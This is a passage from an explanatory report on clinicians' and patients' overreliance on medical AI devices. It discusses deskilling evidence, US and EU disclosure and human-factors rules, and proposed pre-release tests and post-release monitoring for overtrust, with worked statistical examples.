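The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Relying on AI could therefore change how doctors look for growths only while they use it, without any loss of skill. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about 5 percentage points, and the difference between the two studies could be due to chance. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues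 in which detection without AI did not decline, though improvement with practice may have hidden a loss.

A loss of unaided skill would matter even in a clinic that never switches its AI off, because doctors need that skill to notice the AI's errors. Suppose a device finds 90 of 100 growths and a doctor finds 80% of those it misses. Together they miss 2. If the doctor later finds only 60%, the number missed doubles to 4, but the combined detection rate falls only from 98% to 96%. A clinic that tracks only assisted performance could easily overlook the decline.

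The doctor's trust would also become less well calibrated. Before losing skill, the doctor noticed 8 of the device's 10 misses and would have estimated its detection rate at about 92% (90 of 98 known growths). Afterwards, the doctor would notice only 6 misses and estimate the rate at about 94% (90 of 96). The device would still find only 90% of growths, but the doctor would trust it more because they noticed fewer of its misses.

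### From the laboratory to the hospital

The AI was wrong unusually often in most of these experiments. It erred in 30% of the main cases in the 2023 mammography experiment, 47% of those in Taib and colleagues' study, and half of those in Kim and colleagues' and Qazi and colleagues' studies. The experiments show that clinicians are vulnerable to wrong advice, but they do not measure how much harm it does in practice.

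A simple calculation shows how much the error rate matters. Let m be the share of cancers that an AI misses, L the fall in readers' detection of those cancers, and G the rise in their detection of the cancers it finds. The AI increases the total number of cancers found when:

(1 − m) × G > m × L

In Taib and colleagues' study, detection of the cancers that the AI missed fell by 32 percentage points (L). The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers (35%), so it would have to raise detection of the other 26 by more than 17 points to compensate. If it missed only 10% of cancers, a gain of 3.6 points would be enough. The same degree of automation bias could therefore make an AI harmful in the laboratory and beneficial in a hospital, which is consistent with the better results in the Swedish trial.

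However, L may change. Clinicians who rarely see an AI fail have less reason to check it, so they may miss a larger share of its errors in a hospital than in an experiment. But they may also take more care when a real patient could be harmed.

Automation bias harms real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of heart recordings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. Accepted errors are hard to count in everyday care because someone has to discover them first. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), cardiologists reported significant false statements in 6.5% of a model's responses and usually caught them, but that count may omit false statements that no cardiologist noticed.

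Laboratory studies also largely leave out legal risk. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. According to a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites, the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist described the strain of being responsible for a system that doctors can't inspect or change.

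Legal pressure can make clinicians rely on output they don't trust. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. Nobody could sue them over a test scan, so experiments with test scans may understate how many false alarms hospitals follow up.

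## What must makers and clinics disclose, and how can a device be tested for overtrust?

Rules on medical AI can require makers and clinics to tell people that AI is present, to tell them how well it performs and for whom, or to show that people can use it safely. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and publishes guidance on how to comply with the law. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that "should" in such guidance marks a recommendation, so makers may use another method that satisfies the law. In the European Union, makers must follow device law and, increasingly, the AI Act, a general law on AI.

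| Rule | Main duty | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California and Texas notice laws | AI is present | Binding on clinics and practitioners |
| US rules on device labels and quality | Directions for use, safe use | Binding |
| FDA guidance on decision-support software | Clinicians can check the advice | Final, not binding |
| FDA guidance on human-factors information | Safe use | Final, not binding |
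| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | All three | Draft when last listed, in July 2026 |
| FDA paper on generative AI devices | Performance, safe use | For discussion only |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Performance, safe use | Binding |
| AI Act, Article 50 | AI is present | Binding since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Performance, safe use | Binding for devices from August 2028 |

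### Telling people that AI is present

In the United States, requirements to tell patients about AI use come mainly from state law. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in effect since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's health that generative AI writes for a clinic. The clinic must state that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, in effect since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients.

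Neither law requires the notice to state how accurate the AI is. A patient in Texas may learn that AI contributed to a diagnosis but not whether it made the diagnosis more reliable. California also waives the notice when a professional has reviewed the AI's output, although clinicians often accept output that is wrong.

FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that a device's label state that it uses AI and explain what the AI does. The recommendation concerns users, and FDA counts patients as users if they operate the device, interpret its output or make decisions based on it. A patient whose radiologist uses AI software might never see the label.

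Article 50 of the AI Act requires makers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty covers a chatbot that asks about symptoms, but not software that reads a scan for a doctor. Article 26, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make or support decisions about people to tell those people. The listed uses include hiring and emergency triage, but not medical devices in general. Even after 2028, the Act won't usually require a hospital to tell patients that AI software read their scans.

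### Telling people how well it performs

US law already requires labels to give directions that let the intended user operate a device safely. For AI devices, the FDA's draft recommends that makers report performance with confidence intervals and break it down by characteristics such as age, sex, disease severity, clinic and equipment. It also recommends listing known limitations, such as a rare form of a disease that hardly appeared in the training data.

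The draft's examples of performance measures include the share of positive results that are correct. The wearer of the heart watch in the first section needs this figure to judge an alert, but it is only one option, so a label could follow the draft without including it.

FDA supports providing such information by stating that it can more than double people's willingness to use a device, but greater willingness doesn't show that their trust is better calibrated. FDA also warns in the draft that telling users about a serious risk, such as poor performance in one group of patients, may not be enough to control that risk. It adds that badly designed explanations can mislead users, so makers should test them.

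Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires instructions that cover a high-risk system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Most AI-enabled devices that an outside body must assess before sale count as high-risk. Cooley reports that a regulation amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

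Until then, the EU's Medical Device Regulation remains the main law for these devices. It already requires makers to describe performance and remaining risks, reduce the risk of user errors and monitor devices after release. Mondaq noted that the provisional deal exempted machinery, but not medical devices, from direct application of the AI Act, so both laws would probably apply to medical devices. The European Commission can limit this overlap by restricting particular AI Act duties through further legal acts, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

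### Showing that people can use it safely

US quality rules require makers of certain devices to verify and validate their designs. How much evidence about users they should send the FDA is a matter of guidance, which the agency began applying on 1 August 2026. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) sorts submissions into three categories:

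- **Category 1:** The maker sends a conclusion and short summary because a change doesn't affect how people use the device.
- **Category 2:** The maker explains why the FDA doesn't need a new user test.
- **Category 3:** The maker sends a full report with a user test.

A new touchscreen for programming an implanted drug pump belongs in category 3 because it changes critical tasks, meaning those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. But FDA places an improved algorithm for finding digestive-tract growths in category 1 if the interface, users and label stay the same.

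This is sensible if the only risk is that people will misread the screen or press the wrong button, but it can miss overtrust, which depends on how and how often the algorithm fails. A better algorithm gives doctors fewer errors to learn from, so they may check it less carefully. The example is also hard to square with the draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. If the label states the algorithm's performance, an improvement would normally change the label, and the submission would no longer fit category 1. It could still fall into category 2, which requires no new test.

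Some software is exempt from these rules because it isn't legally a device. American law excludes certain decision-support software from the definition if the health professionals using it can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or gives recommendations to patients.

The FDA considers automation bias when interpreting this exclusion. According to its guidance, the bias can cause errors of both commission and omission, and urgency makes it worse because clinicians have less time to consider other information. The FDA therefore still treats software for urgent decisions as a device. For example, it would oversee a tool that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, but generally not one that predicts longer-term risk from routine data.

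In its 2022 guidance, quoted in JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, the FDA warned that automation bias may be more likely when software gives one answer instead of a list. The 2026 version's passage on automation bias omits this warning. The FDA now generally doesn't enforce device rules for software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A list isn't always safer. In an experiment described in the previous section, a list made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

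Clinicians may also miss errors in advice that they are able to review. The AI-trained doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial could examine each case themselves, yet they did worse when the advice contained errors. FDA says makers may sometimes need usability testing to show that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation, but it doesn't recommend such testing in every case.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on AI, and can disregard a system's output or stop the system. Article 26 requires clinics and other users to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Awareness alone may not be enough, because training about automation bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error in Skitka and colleagues' experiments.

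The evidence on trust most strongly supports the duty to show that people can use a device safely. Labels that only mention AI haven't helped people tell right output from wrong. Performance information can help if it identifies when a device is likely to fail, but people may misread or ignore it. A user test measures whether the device, label and training work together. Telling patients that AI is present may still be justified, whatever it does to their trust, because they have a right to know.

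### A test before release

No rule described above prescribes a standard test for overtrust, but a maker could build one from the methods in earlier sections, with participants who resemble the eventual users. Tests of a hospital device should include inexperienced clinicians, who accept more wrong findings, and tests of a home device should include older people and people with low health literacy.

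Testers should use real cases with known answers. The errors should be ones the device made during development or validation, because invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Testers should include both false alarms and misses, along with cases from any group for which the device works less well. They should not remove difficult cases as "low quality". FDA warns that software can seem more accurate than it is if a quality filter discards hard images.

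The maker would randomly assign participants to four groups. One group would judge the cases without the device. The other three would use the same device but receive different descriptions of it. The table shows hypothetical results.

| What participants hear | Correct output accepted | Wrong output accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The device is automatic | 80% | 40% |
| The device uses AI | 70% | 30% |
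| The device uses AI, and how accurate it is for each type of case | 80% | 20% |

Mentioning AI lowers acceptance of correct and wrong output by the same amount here, so it makes people warier but no better at spotting errors. Also disclosing the AI's accuracy for each type of case helps them reject wrong output while still accepting correct advice.

Comparison with the unaided group shows how many of the mistakes the device causes. If 15% of the unaided group make the same mistakes, the device accounts for about 25 of the 40 percentage points in the first row.

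Participants should repeat the test with new cases after several weeks of ordinary use. Trust can rise during a long run without visible errors, so a test on the first day may underestimate overreliance. The unaided group should also repeat the test, because practice alone can change performance. Asking the other groups to judge some cases without the device would show whether they have lost skill.

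Devices that act on the body need a safer test for overtrust. A maker can test whether patients notice a wrong dose of insulin by connecting the pump's controls to a simulated patient, so that no one receives the dose. Wearers of a powered knee could walk in a safety harness while the knee mistimes an occasional step. Testers would record whether the wearers hold a rail, slow down or switch the knee off. People may take more risks when they know they can't be hurt, so these tests could overestimate dangerous reliance.

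Some of the methods under discussion for testing generative AI would not measure reliance. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the FDA's options, which range from tests on past patient data to randomised studies. One option, shadow deployment, runs a system on current patients' data without affecting their care. This can reveal the system's errors, but not whether clinicians would accept them.

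### How many planted errors are enough?

A maker has to choose how often the device will be wrong in the test and report that rate with the results. If the device errs in 2% of outputs, as it might in practice, a participant who judges 200 cases will see only four errors. Adding more errors would produce more data, but participants might become unusually careful, and the accuracy stated on the label would no longer match the device's accuracy in the test.

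With only four device errors, the test can't reliably identify which users trust the device too much. Someone who accepts two of the four has a measured overreliance rate of 50%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 85%.

It can estimate the average for a group, but the margin of error depends on how participants' decisions cluster:

Standard error = √{p(1 − p) ÷ (N × k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]}

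N is the number of people, k is the number of errors each one sees, and p is the share of errors they accept. The last term, ρ, measures how alike one person's decisions are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than decisions by different people, and 1 if each person accepts either every error or none. The table assumes that people accept 30% of errors and that ρ is 0.2. The margin is 1.96 times the standard error.

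| People | Errors each | Decisions about errors | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 120 | ±10 points |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | ±8 points |
| 150 | 4 | 600 | ±5 points |

Recruiting five times as many people halves the margin, but showing each person five times as many errors barely narrows it, because someone who is careless once tends to be careless again. An analyst who treated all 600 decisions in the second row as independent would report a margin of ±4 points instead of ±8. The FDA similarly warns that repeated measurements from the same patient can make confidence intervals too narrow.

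The margin of error matters when a maker has to meet a set maximum. Suppose the maker decides in advance that users may accept at most 35% of the device's errors. If 30 people see four errors each and accept 30% of them, the true rate could be as high as 40%, so the test doesn't show that the device meets the maximum. With 150 people and the same observed rate, the upper confidence limit is just under 35%, and the device would pass. The FDA's draft recommends judging a device's accuracy by confidence limits and criteria set beforehand, and the same approach would suit a test of its users.

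These margins leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of errors. If every participant sees the same four errors, one unusually obvious error could lower the whole result. Testers can reduce this problem by drawing a different set for each participant from a larger pool of the device's errors.

### What monitoring can add after release

Even a good test lasts only a few weeks, but users may keep a device for years, and its accuracy can change in that time. Under FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), makers can ask the agency to authorise planned changes to an AI device in advance. They can then introduce those changes without another submission, and users may keep habits they learned with the older version.

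Makers could use device logs and customer reports to track how often people override the device, switch it off or complain about it. A sudden rise in overrides after an update could be a sign of a new fault or a confusing screen. Large differences between hospitals could be a sign that staff at one of them need better training, or that the device works badly for some patients. To compare these rates, makers need to know how many people used each version and how often.

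Overtrust is much harder to see in the same records, because a user who accepts a wrong output has no reason to override it or complain. Suppose a device produces 1,000 outputs a month and 50 are wrong.

| | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 40 | 10 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 60 | 20 |
| Override rate | 10% | 3% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 40 |

A maker that saw only the override rate might conclude that users were happier with the device, even though they were accepting four times as many errors. Complaints would probably fall too, because users were noticing fewer errors. An improved device could produce the same drop in both.

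Checking a random sample of accepted outputs would distinguish the two explanations. If experts reviewed 200 each month, they would expect to find about two errors in the first month and eight in the sixth. Clinics could also add old cases with known device errors to a clinician's workload and reveal each one immediately after the clinician decides. This would measure overreliance during normal work and give clinicians feedback they rarely get.

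Shut-off rates can show that people are abandoning a device but not why, as with the insulin pump discussed earlier. A short question when someone switches the device off could help identify the reason.

The FDA is still deciding how much to rely on such monitoring. In September 2025 it asked for advice on measuring how AI-enabled devices perform in real use, according to Crowell & Moring. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, seeks views on monitoring generative AI. The FDA asks, among other things, whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for robust monitoring afterwards, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments on the paper.

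The case for that exchange is weakest for products that patients use alone. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's paper recognises that some users may not be able to identify wrong output. Those users won't report the errors they miss, so a maker would need to test for overtrust before release or check accepted outputs afterwards.
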